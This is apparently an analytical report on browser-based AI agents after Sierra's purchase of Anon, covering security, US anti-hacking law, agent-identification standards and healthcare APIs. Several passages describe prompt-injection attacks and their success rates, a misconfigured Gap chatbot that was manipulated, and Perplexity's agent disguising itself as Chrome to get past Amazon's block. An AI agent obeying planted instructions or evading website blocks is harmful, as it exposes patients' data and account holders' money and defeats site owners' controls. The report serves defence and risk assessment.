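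The danger is greatest when an agent has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Stilla, which sells an AI assistant with all three abilities, concedes that no AI system can yet fully prevent prompt injection. An agent that handles prior authorization also has all three, because it reads patients' records, opens documents that other people wrote, and submits forms. A clinic can't remove any of these abilities without stopping the agent's work.

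Sierra's agents already read messages from customers, any of whom could be an attacker. An agent with a browser also reads pages and files from other organisations. An insurer is unlikely to attack a clinic, but its portal may display messages and documents from other sources.

Chawla quotes test results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic measured how often an attack succeeded with all of its safeguards switched on:

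| Setting | Attacker's attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | One | 8% |
| Computer use | Unlimited | 50% |
| Coding | Not specified | 0% |

Anthropic has since released newer models, which may resist attacks better. The 8% is the share of attacks that succeed, so the share of jobs affected depends on how often the agent meets an attack. If an agent reads a million pages a year and one in 10,000 contains an attack, it would meet 100 attacks and follow about eight. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the account allows the agent to do. A successful attack might add a false note to a file or send money.

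The 50% figure is more relevant to a bank, because an attacker targeting a bank can keep sending it documents. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance of success, nine attempts would give the attacker better than even odds, and unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. Since the rate stopped at 50%, some of the test scenarios probably resisted everything the attacker tried. A company could look for tasks like those and give them to its agents first.

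Chawla attributes the gap between computer use and coding to the environment, since the model was the same. That is plausible, because an agent on the web reads far more text from strangers. But the attacks in the two tests may also have differed in strength, so the 0% doesn't mean coding agents are immune.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. Binance published its account of the theft on 3 November, two days before Sierra announced the Anon deal.

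The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that builds Binance's wallets tried to install an AI coding tool. Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* that he clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common tool for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

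In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he went through several rounds of interviews with a company that didn't exist, then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used his computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs Binance's transactions. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets holding 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, and then moved on to others.

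By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion. Cabral (2026) reported in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* that the exchange also rebuilt systems and cancelled the affected engineers' credentials. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation.

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert said the company's AI tools had become part of the attack. The attackers seem to have used the tool from an employee's computer, as the employee could have, and none of these accounts describes a web page that misled it. The theft is therefore weak evidence about prompt injection or browser agents.

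A company probably has to protect everyone who can give its agent orders. Even if a clinic encrypts its portal password, a thief who controls a clerk's computer could ask the agent to open the portal and download a hundred patients' files. The agent would have valid access, and the instructions would appear to come from the clerk.

### Mistakes with valid access

Agents often fail at long jobs. Most failures only waste time, but an agent with a login can also make changes in the account. Suppose it confuses two patients with the same name and updates the wrong one's address. The insurer then mails a letter about that patient's treatment to a stranger, and correcting the address afterwards doesn't undo the disclosure.

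An agent's speed makes this worse. A clerk who misunderstands a new form may get 20 cases wrong before a colleague notices at the end of the day, while an agent that makes the same mistake could submit 400 overnight. The clinic can limit the harm by capping the number of submissions until someone has checked the first few.

### Defences and their limits

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, advises companies that deploy agents to isolate them, give them as little access as possible and monitor them. For a browser agent, the main options work unevenly against the three risks:

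| Defence | Stolen login | Misled agent | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep passwords from the model | Closes one route to theft | No protection once signed in | No effect |
| Narrow account | Thief can do less | Agent can do less | Agent can do less |
| List of permitted sites | No effect on a thief's own browser | Blocks unlisted sites | Little effect |
| Human approval | Thief can bypass it | Works if the reviewer notices | Works if the reviewer notices |
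| Logs | The website's log may reveal it | Help with repairs afterwards | Help with repairs afterwards |

The harness fills in the login box itself, so the model never receives the password. The model only produces an instruction such as "sign in to the portal", and planted text can't make it reveal a password it doesn't have. But once signed in, the agent can still misuse the account.

A narrow account is the only one of these defences that reduces the harm in all three cases. A hospital could use the kind of restricted account that Cigna Healthcare's portal allows, and a bank could use one that lets the agent read documents but not move money. However, the website has to offer such accounts, and many small portals probably have only one kind of user. Even a narrow account must give the agent access to the records of the patients it is working on.

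If the harness has a list of permitted sites, it blocks every other address, so a misled agent can't send records to an attacker's website. The agent could still send them through a permitted site, for example by attaching them to a message in the portal. If a portal moves its login page to a new address, the agent can't log in until someone updates the list.

Human approval is most useful just before a step that nobody can undo, such as a wire transfer. If a hospital's agent submits 1,000 requests a day and a nurse spends 30 seconds checking each, the checks take more than eight hours. If only 5% need approval, they take 25 minutes, but the hospital then needs a reliable way to pick out the risky ones. A bank could require approval for any payment to a new recipient. The reviewer should see the actual form, because a misled agent may write a misleading summary. Even then, the reviewer may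 stop reading the requests after hundreds of correct ones.

A bank should have a second employee approve large payments on a different device, because approval from the same computer used to place the order would not have helped in a case like Binance's.

Logs let a hospital work out which patients a mistake affected. But if the agent shares the clerk's session, the insurer's log will record everything the agent did under her name. In work collected by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, researchers propose that people delegate limited authority to an agent in a way that others can verify and trace. Giving the agent its own account is a simple version of this. The hospital also has to protect its own logs, because recordings of a portal contain the same patient data as the portal.

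### What Sierra publishes about its safeguards

Sierra has published more about protecting conversations than about protecting logins. Sierra's *Defense in depth in the age of agents* describes four layers and admits a weakness in each:

- Company documents keep the agent's answers accurate, but someone may have planted instructions in them.
- Written rules tell the agent what to do, but a persistent customer's messages compete with them for the model's attention.
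- Other AI models, called supervisors, check messages and replies, but they share some of the agent's limitations.
- Fixed checks in ordinary code can't be talked out of their job, but they catch only what somebody defined in advance.

Sierra's *Confidence in every conversation* adds that a supervisor can correct a reply or pass the case to a person, and that other software reviews every conversation afterwards. Sierra also pays outside testers to attack its agents, with millions of attempts so far. It hasn't said how often the attacks succeed, so a bank can't compare Sierra's agents with Anthropic's results.

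One attack on Sierra's customers became public. According to EMARKETER, Sierra said a "bad actor" tried to manipulate more than a dozen clients' agents and succeeded only with the clothing retailer Gap's, whose safeguards had been "inadvertently misconfigured". McLaughlin and Holmes reported in *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* that the Gap agent answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. Sierra apologised. The result was embarrassing but harmless. A misconfigured agent with access to a customer's bank account could do much more damage.

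Adversa AI's assessment, *Sierra Agent Security Risks*, counts such an incident against Sierra. Adversa AI sells protection against these risks, so it has a reason to stress them. The assessment also credits Sierra with limiting what a misled agent can do, partly because the agents can't run code or access a computer's files. Browser use would weaken this point in Sierra's favour, since an agent that files prior authorizations has to download and upload documents.

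Sierra would also need to redesign its fixed checks. It can withhold the tools for changing an account until the customer has proved who they are. With an API this is simple, because looking up an address and changing it are separate tools. In a browser, the agent does both by clicking and typing. To block only the change, the harness has to identify the button or page that makes it, and a change to the portal's design could break that check.

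In *Trust and reliability*, Sierra promises that agents' dealings with clients' systems are "deterministic and controlled", which is difficult to guarantee on another company's website. Sierra also masks personal data, but a browser agent has to enter a patient's real date of birth into a portal, which may then display it on the next page. Sierra could better protect logins by treating passwords and one-time codes like payment card numbers, which pass through separate systems and never reach the AI models.

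Sierra lists many certifications and compliance standards, including SOC 2 and two from the standards body ISO. It wrote that when an agent helps a patient refill a prescription or helps set up a wire transfer, one ISO certificate ensures that customer data is protected and the other ensures that the agent's actions are "grounded and explainable". These claims are too strong, because the certificates cover how a company manages its risks and can't guarantee that an agent will handle a particular transfer correctly.

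Mason wrote that Anon and Sierra served many of the same companies "with the same expectations for security and reliability". He didn't say whether Sierra's certifications will cover Anon's systems, or where those systems will keep clients' sessions. A bank or hospital can request Sierra's security documents, and it should get both answers in writing before it shares a login.

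## Can a website refuse an agent that has its user's permission?

In the US, a website's owner can usually block an agent even if the account holder wants to use it, and can close the account if the site's terms forbid automated use. It is less clear when the owner can sue the company that runs the agent. In August 2026, a federal appeals court decided that Amazon was unlikely to win such a case under the main anti-hacking law. But the software in that case worked through a browser on the shopper's computer, and Anon's browsers ran on Anon's servers by default.

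### Who has agreed to what

Sierra's agents might use some accounts that belong to consumers. Suppose a mortgage lender's agent needs proof of a borrower's income, and the borrower gives the lender permission to have the agent sign in to her account with her employer's payroll company. She has accepted the payroll company's terms, and the lender has a contract with Sierra. The payroll company has agreed only to serve the borrower and may never have heard of Sierra.

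Other accounts belong to Sierra's clients, such as a hospital's account with an insurer. The hospital accepted the terms of the insurer's portal and hired Sierra to do work its clerks used to do. US health privacy rules require the hospital to have a contract with any vendor that handles patients' data for it, but that contract doesn't bind the insurer.

In both cases the account holder has agreed, but possibly nobody has asked the website's owner. The hospital is in a better position to ask, because it already does business with the insurer and could negotiate a clause that lets its contractors use software in the portal. A single borrower can hardly negotiate with a payroll company.

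An agent that works on the client's own website avoids the problem, because the company that owns the website also deployed the agent. Decagon's example of an agent that fills in a bank's form for the bank's customers works this way.

### What counts as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, makes it illegal to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorization or beyond the access one has. It is a criminal law, but a company that lost at least $5,000 within a year can also sue under it (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). A court therefore has to decide who accessed the computer and whether they had authorization.

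The older case that most threatens browser agents is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Power ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. In a promotion, it used its members' Facebook accounts, with their permission, to send invitations to their friends. Facebook told Power by letter to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

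The court held that the members' permission was arguably enough at first, but not after Facebook told Power to stop. It compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank, which can throw him out even if the friend objects. But the court also held that merely breaking a website's terms of use doesn't violate the CFAA. An insurer whose terms forbid automation would therefore have a much stronger case after telling Sierra to stop.

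In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to search a licence plate database that he was allowed to use only for police work. The Supreme Court decided that he hadn't violated the CFAA, because a person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their motive. By the same reasoning, a clerk who may open a patient's file doesn't violate the CFAA by opening it for a reason the insurer dislikes, but the decision doesn't settle whether Sierra may open the file with her login.

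In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, hiQ had copied LinkedIn profiles that anyone could view without logging in, and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that copying public data like this is not access "without authorization", even though LinkedIn had objected. But a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a note from the law firm Ropes & Gray. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

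A company can therefore win under the anti-hacking law and still lose under contract law. The ruling on public pages is also little help to an agent inside an insurer's portal, where almost everything is behind a login.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant is an agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's agents in its store. Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued four days later.

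Amazon's main complaint was that Perplexity had hidden its agent by identifying it as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon argued that Perplexity had gone where it had expressly been told not to go, and that it made no difference that the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (complaint quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had called Amazon's earlier legal threat bullying. It responded to the lawsuit by arguing that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that interfered with its advertising and upselling, according to a note by the law firm Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Perplexity's legal argument was that only its users had accessed Amazon's servers.

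Amazon won an initial court order against Perplexity on 9 March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney, relying on *Power Ventures*, found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the CFAA and a similar California law. She ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit paused her order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

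At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy. Another judge noted that Congress hadn't written the 1986 law with AI in mind, according to a report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the three judges cancelled the order. They relied on a description of how Comet works:

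1. The browser on the shopper's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
4. The shopper's browser carries out the click and contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. They wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

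A company like Perplexity can violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but the judges had to decide whether Perplexity or the shopper was using the tool. Perplexity's servers chose the clicks, which is a fair argument for treating Perplexity as the user, but the judges said that sending instructions isn't the same as gaining access. The decision therefore depends heavily on which computer connects to the website.

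The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken the CFAA, shoppers who used Comet might have helped commit a crime. The judges also wrote that a ban would "impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The judges kept the ruling narrow. They decided only whether Amazon could have a ban while the case continued. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote, and in a footnote they preserved Amazon's right to control access through its terms of service. The law firm WSGR described the decision as the first by a federal appeals court on agents and the CFAA. Courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow it.

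Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, relying more on contract law (Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026)). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicts with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If the accusation concerns whether those servers contacted Amazon, it could undermine the fact the ruling depends on.

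No court seems to have ruled on the new complaint by early December 2026. Amazon could also take the August decision to the Supreme Court. The usual limit is 90 days, which would run out on about 9 December unless the Court extended it.

### Why Sierra can't rely on Perplexity's win

In Anon's documented design, Anon's own servers contacted the website. This differed from Comet on the point that mattered most to the judges. If Sierra keeps this design, its servers will connect directly to the insurer's portal. That looks more like *Power Ventures*, in which the court assumed without much discussion that Power itself had accessed Facebook. Ropes & Gray warns that cases involving agents that contact another company's servers directly may turn out differently from Perplexity's.

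Sierra could instead run the browser on the hospital's computers and send it instructions, as Perplexity does. This would be safer because the session would stay inside the hospital. However, the hospital would have to maintain the computers, and Sierra would have less control when something went wrong. The hospital would also be the one accessing the portal, so the insurer might take action against the hospital instead of Sierra.

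Law professor Eric Goldman raised this problem for Perplexity's users in comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. He said Amazon might have claims against the shoppers if Perplexity isn't responsible. He also thought that a software maker that helps its users enough could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become responsible itself. He compared Perplexity with RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. Ticketmaster won its case against RMG in 2007 on several legal theories, even though the brokers apparently operated the software.

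Contract law depends less on where the browser runs. A hospital that accepted a ban on automated access breaks its agreement whether the browser runs in its own office or in Sierra's data centre. Sierra may never have accepted the portal's terms, which would make it harder for the insurer to sue Sierra for breaking them. The insurer could still claim, for example, that Sierra wrongfully caused the hospital to break its contract. WSGR list this claim among the questions the Ninth Circuit left open, along with trespass and a copyright law against bypassing technical protections.

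A website's owner can also block the agent. Meta's assistant Muse, which launched in September 2026, resembles Anon's design because it runs on Meta's servers and keeps the user's login in secure storage there. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta declined. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September, and users saw a message that an unauthorized agent had violated the terms of their account. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

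A block could harm Sierra's clients more than a lawsuit would. If an insurer suspended a hospital's account, the hospital's clerks might lose access along with the agent and have to file every request by phone or fax until the insurer restored the account.

### Should an agent have to identify itself?

Browsers send each website a short text, called a user-agent string, that names the browser. Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves in this string, according to the complaint that Educated Guesswork quoted. Perplexity declined to do so. In the dispute over Muse, an Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

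There are good security reasons for this. If an agent looks like an ordinary customer, the website can't easily tell it from a thief with a stolen session. An insurer that finds 400 wrong requests in one morning would also want to know whether they came from a hospital clerk, the hospital's AI agent or an intruder, and whom to call.

But a website that can recognise agents can also refuse them for commercial reasons. Amazon earned about $68 billion from advertising last year, according to TechSpot, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product may ignore the advertisements. USV, an investor in Anon, saw an agent as a new kind of browser and thought people should be free to choose their own. The digital rights group EFF and the browser maker Mozilla supported Perplexity in a joint submission, *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible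 Data Collection* (2026).

The restaurant comparison is weaker than Amazon suggests, because a delivery app sells the restaurant's food to the app's own customers, while Comet's users already have accounts with Amazon. The browser comparison is also limited, because a browser doesn't decide what to buy. A faulty browser usually affects only its user, whereas a faulty agent could place thousands of bad orders for thousands of people.

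One could reasonably hold that an agent must identify itself to a website but need not obey the website's refusal. But an agent's maker has little reason to identify the agent if the website will then block it. Anon's 2024 documentation described features meant to keep automated traffic from being flagged.

### How an agent can prove who runs it

A user-agent string is easy to fake, so it is weak proof of an agent's identity. A stronger method, Web Bot Auth, uses cryptographic signatures and builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024. OpenAI and Cloudflare adopted Web Bot Auth in 2025.

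The agent's operator creates two matching keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. Each time the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign details such as the requested site's address and the time. That site fetches the public key and checks the signature. Only someone with the private key could have produced the signature, and a copied one soon expires.

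An insurer could make a hospital's account safer by creating a separate account for the hospital's agent and accepting requests from that account only if Sierra has signed them. A thief who stole the agent's session cookie but not Sierra's private key couldn't use the cookie. The insurer could also block Sierra's agent after a fault without locking out the hospital's clerks.

The signature proves which company operates the agent, but it doesn't prove that the hospital gave permission or that the agent will behave. The insurer would still need the hospital to register the agent. In October 2025 Visa introduced the Trusted Agent Protocol for shopping, in which an agent can also send the shop signed information about the customer and the purchase. These methods make it easier for a website to admit or refuse a trusted agent, but none of them obliges it to let one in.

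### Which of Sierra's uses are on firmer ground

Sierra's safest uses are those in which the website's owner has agreed or the pages are public:

| Use | Owner's position | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A client's own website | Has agreed | Little over access |
| Public records on a county website | Open to everyone | Terms of use |
| A hospital's account, with the insurer's written consent | Has agreed | Going beyond the consent |
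| A hospital's account, without the insurer's consent | Unknown | Breach of terms, then the CFAA if the insurer objects |
| A borrower's payroll account | Usually unknown | The same, with many separate users |
| Any account after the owner has refused | Has refused | The CFAA and contract claims |

Websites are generally less likely to refuse an agent that uses a client's account than one that uses a consumer's. An insurer, for example, loses no advertising revenue when an agent fills out its authorization forms, and a complete request may save its staff a phone call. One agreement with a large insurer could also cover every request a hospital sends it, and perhaps those from all of Sierra's hospital clients.

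But insurers may have their own reason to refuse. If an agent makes it almost free to file a request or appeal a rejection, hospitals will probably file more requests and appeals, which the insurer will have to review. An insurer that tolerated a few agents might object once they became common. Under *Power Ventures*, an insurer's silence protects Sierra's clients only until the insurer objects, so they would be wise to get written consent before they depend on an agent.

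Consumer accounts are harder because Sierra would need the consent of many website owners who have no business relationship with its client. An agent that signs in for 10,000 borrowers might use hundreds of payroll and insurance sites, each with different terms. Sierra's partnership with Plaid reduces this work for bank data, although Plaid has had disputes with banks and customers over access.

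## Will APIs make browser agents unnecessary?

APIs will probably arrive first at large insurers and lenders, where Sierra's customers have the most work. Small offices will take longer, and some of the new standards for agents still rely on web pages. Plaid, the company Anon compared itself to, has already been through a similar move to APIs with banks.

### How Plaid moved from passwords to APIs

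In its early years, Plaid worked much as Anon later did. Few US banks offered an API, so a customer who wanted to connect a budgeting app typed her bank password into a Plaid window. Plaid's software then signed in to the bank's website and copied her transactions from the pages, a practice called screen scraping.

Customers sued Plaid in 2020, alleging that its login windows imitated the banks' own and that it collected more data than the apps needed. Plaid denied wrongdoing but agreed in 2021 to settle for $58 million, and a federal judge gave final approval in July 2022.

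Before the lawsuit, Plaid had already begun switching to banks' APIs, signing agreements with JPMorgan Chase in 2018 and Wells Fargo in 2019. It later moved much of its traffic to APIs. Customers using these connections log in through OAuth, so Plaid doesn't receive their passwords. The change made much of Plaid's page-reading software unnecessary, but app makers still paid Plaid because they didn't want to maintain connections to thousands of banks themselves.

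A bank that controls an API can also charge for it. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law, gives US consumers a right to electronic data about their own accounts. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that implemented this right and banned access fees. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Includes Payment Apps and Data Brokers in Final Rule 1033*, the rule set compliance dates from 2026 to 2030, starting with the largest institutions, and exempted banks with assets of $850 million or less, so the smallest banks would not have had to share data under it.

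The CFPB reopened the rule in August 2025 and asked whether banks should be able to charge for data access after all (American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*). That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the 2024 version while the agency reconsidered it. A year after reopening the rule, the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026)). The text was not yet public, but the CFPB had been considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests (PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026)).

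A final rule is unlikely before 2027. The White House review can last 90 days or more, and the public then usually gets another 60 days to comment, according to Bloom Credit, a credit data company. Lawsuits could add to the delay. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees.

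Banks haven't waited for the rule. JPMorgan Chase told data companies in July 2025 that it would charge them, and in September it reached an agreement with Plaid that included fees. Neither company published the price.

Browser agents could limit the fees banks charge for data through APIs. If a company spends 50 cents to have an agent read a page, it might pay 30 cents for the same data through an API but wouldn't pay $2. But a bank that blocks browser agents can charge as much as the data is worth to the buyer.

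### What Anon's benchmark measured

Anon published its own evidence on how ready websites are for agents in February 2026, while it was promoting AgentGate, its service for signing up agents as users. Its software collected each site's public pages, documentation and rules for automated visitors. It then sent a summary to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, which awarded points in seven categories. These are the averages that Anon reported:

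| Category | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can read the site | 20 | 18.4 |
| Easy signup | 20 | 14.3 |
| API documentation | 20 | 13.3 |
| Little blocking of automated visitors | 15 | 14.0 |
| Features made for agents | 10 | 4.2 |
| Public prices | 8 | 6.5 |
| Automated setup after signup | 7 | 3.1 |
| Penalty if an agent can't sign up alone | −25 | −24.7 |

An AI judge can tell a full API reference from a page that only mentions an API, which Anon's earlier keyword search couldn't. But when Anon just asked the judge for a score out of 100, the same site could get 45 in one run and 72 in the next. Setting fixed points for each category reduced the variation to about 3 points either way.

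The 844 domains had a mean score of 53.0. Anon's *We benchmarked 163 SaaS companies for agent readiness. Nobody scored above 80* found a mean of 60.1 in a separate analysis of 163 software companies. The database company MongoDB came first with 78.

The 25-point penalty for requiring a person's help with signup had the largest effect on the scores. Almost every site received it, including 95.1% of the 163 companies. Anon argued that this requirement was the main obstacle to agents, so removing the penalty would hide a real problem.

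MongoDB's score is impossible under these rules. The seven categories add up to 100, so a site that loses 25 points can't score more than 75. Anon wrote that MongoDB had lost the 25 points, yet gave it 78. AssemblyAI, in second place with 77, isn't on Anon's list of companies that avoided the penalty, so its score must be wrong too.

There are other signs of careless scoring. The category averages in the table, including the penalty, add up to 49.1 instead of 53.0. Two sites in the larger set scored above 100. Anon attributed such scores to an overly generous AI judge and acknowledged that the judge could also add incorrectly. Anon didn't apply the penalty to Wix, even though it listed Wix's signup as having a CAPTCHA. One of the 163 sites described as software companies was a personal portfolio.

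Anon also sold a remedy for the problem it measured. It called the lack of independent signup "the market gap AgentGate exists to close", and the 163-company article ends by offering its product. The finding is right that few software companies let an agent open an account alone, but selling the remedy gave Anon a reason to make the penalty large. A smaller penalty would have made the same websites look much readier.

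For Sierra, the penalty matters less than Anon's article suggests. A hospital that files requests with an insurer already has an account, so its agent doesn't need to open one. The agent needs an API that does what the insurer's portal does, and the benchmark didn't test whether any company's API covers everything on its website. Anon also chose software companies that were likely to score well, so the results can't show how many insurers or county offices are ready.

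### The test case of prior authorization

Insurers' approval of treatments is a better test, because the US government is requiring many insurers to build an API for it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the main public health insurance programmes, finalised the rule (CMS-0057-F) in January 2024. The API requirement begins in January 2027.

The API has to handle most of what the clinic's clerk does in the portal. For a knee MRI, the clinic's software would check whether the patient's plan requires authorization and which documents the insurer wants. It would then send the request and receive an approval, a refusal with a specific reason, or a request for more information. The messages use FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records, so software written for one insurer should need few changes to work with another.

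The rule covers these insurers and programmes:

- Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for people who are mostly 65 or older.
- Medicaid, for people on low incomes, and the Children's Health Insurance Program, including the private plans that states hire to run them.
- Insurers that sell individual plans on the federal government's marketplace.

The rule leaves out employers' health plans, which cover more Americans than any other kind of insurance. It also leaves out plans sold on state-run marketplaces, and it doesn't apply to prescription drugs. The same MRI could therefore require an API for a patient with a Medicare Advantage plan and a portal for a patient with insurance from work.

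Suppose, with invented figures, that 45% of a clinic's requests involve plans covered by the rule, and that by summer 2027, 80% of those requests go to plans with a working API. The API could handle 36% of all requests, so the clinic would still need a portal, phone or fax for the other 64%. If insurers later extended the API to employers' plans and 90% of all requests could use it, only 10% would need another method.

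In June 2025, dozens of insurers pledged to go beyond the rule. They said they would offer standard electronic prior authorization by January 2027, including for employers' plans, and answer most complete requests immediately. A large insurer has good reason to do this because it can use most of the same software for all its plans. But the pledge is voluntary and not legally binding.

It is harder to tell how many insurers are ready. *The state of agent readiness* (2026), a scan of 11,620 websites by ora, which grades sites on agent readiness, found healthcare among the least prepared categories in April. But ora tested general standards for AI agents, and an insurer could fail those tests and still have a working FHIR connection for clinics. The result is therefore a better guide to what an ordinary AI agent can do on a healthcare website than to compliance with CMS-0057-F.

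A clinic can use a working API only if its record system supports it. A large hospital can have its software supplier set this up. A practice with three doctors may have to wait for an update or pay for one, and may keep using the portal because its clerk knows how to use it.

An API would also leave some of the hardest work to the agent. The agent would no longer have to find the right button, but it could still choose the wrong doctor's note. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested did not have to use web pages, and they still failed most of their tasks.

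### New standards for agents

CMS-0057-F applies to one kind of job in one country, but technology companies are trying to solve the wider problem with standards that any website can adopt. The most common is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A company that adopts it runs a server that lists tools, such as "look up an order", and describes what each one does and what information it needs. An AI model can choose a tool, supply the information and get the result without a programmer first writing code to connect it to that company's systems.

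In ora's scan, 34% of the sites had an MCP server, but only 3% had one that met the full specification, with clear descriptions and consistent names for the tools. Only about 1% published the login details that an agent needs to connect to an account safely. Many companies have therefore experimented with MCP, but that doesn't mean agents can do useful work in a customer's account.

WebMCP puts the tools inside the web page, so an agent can call a function such as "submit request" instead of looking for a button. This would prevent many clicking errors, but the agent would still need a browser and a login. It often works in a session where the user has already logged in. About 1% of the sites that ora scanned had adopted WebMCP.

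If a site has no such tools, an agent can still work through the page. But ora estimates that this uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens as an MCP call, and that it breaks when the page changes. A task that costs $1 in a browser might cost 1 to 10 cents through MCP. For 20,000 such tasks a year, the total would be $20,000 in a browser and at most $2,000 through MCP.

The agent's operator gets most of this saving, while the website's owner pays to build and maintain the tools. An insurer might build them anyway to reduce phone calls, but a county office that gets 200 requests a year from agents has little reason to.

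### Sierra's own protocol

Sierra is also trying to make it easier for agents to access websites with the owner's consent. Sierra and Meta lead the development of the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, an open standard for agents that deal with companies on one person's behalf. Sierra announced it on 6 October 2026, a month before the Anon deal. The first partners included Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

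A company that adopts the protocol publishes a file at a standard address on its website that lists what agents may do and how they can connect. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, gives the example of an airline. The airline could let any agent search for flights, show a booking only to an agent whose user has signed in, and require the user's approval before the agent buys a ticket. The user could also let the agent see the booking but not change it.

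The Personal Agent Protocol still allows browser agents. A company can offer an API, MCP tools, ordinary web pages or a conversation with its own AI agent. If it offers web pages, the visiting agent's browser proves which session it belongs to and the company sets a cookie, according to the protocol's website. The company can then apply the user's permissions on every page, which Anon's stored sessions did not allow.

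Sierra released version 1.0 of the protocol on 13 November, eight days after it announced the Anon deal. According to *Bret Taylor*, a Sierra page that lists the founder's posts, the protocol is on for everyone who uses Muse, Meta's assistant, and for every merchant on Shopify. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, had signed up as design partners.

Early use was less advanced than one might infer from these numbers. On 17 November, PyTorchKR checked three Shopify shops and Mercury, a banking company, and found that all four still published version 0.4 files, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use. Turkish Airlines already let agents look up fares and bookings but was still working on purchases inside the conversation. Synchrony, a lender that Sierra's announcement presented as a live example, was only exploring what it might offer.

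| Standard | What the website's owner provides | Does the agent need a browser? | Adoption in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | A server with a list of tools | No | 34% of sites scanned by ora, 3% to the full specification |
| WebMCP | Tools inside a web page | Yes | About 1% of sites scanned by ora |
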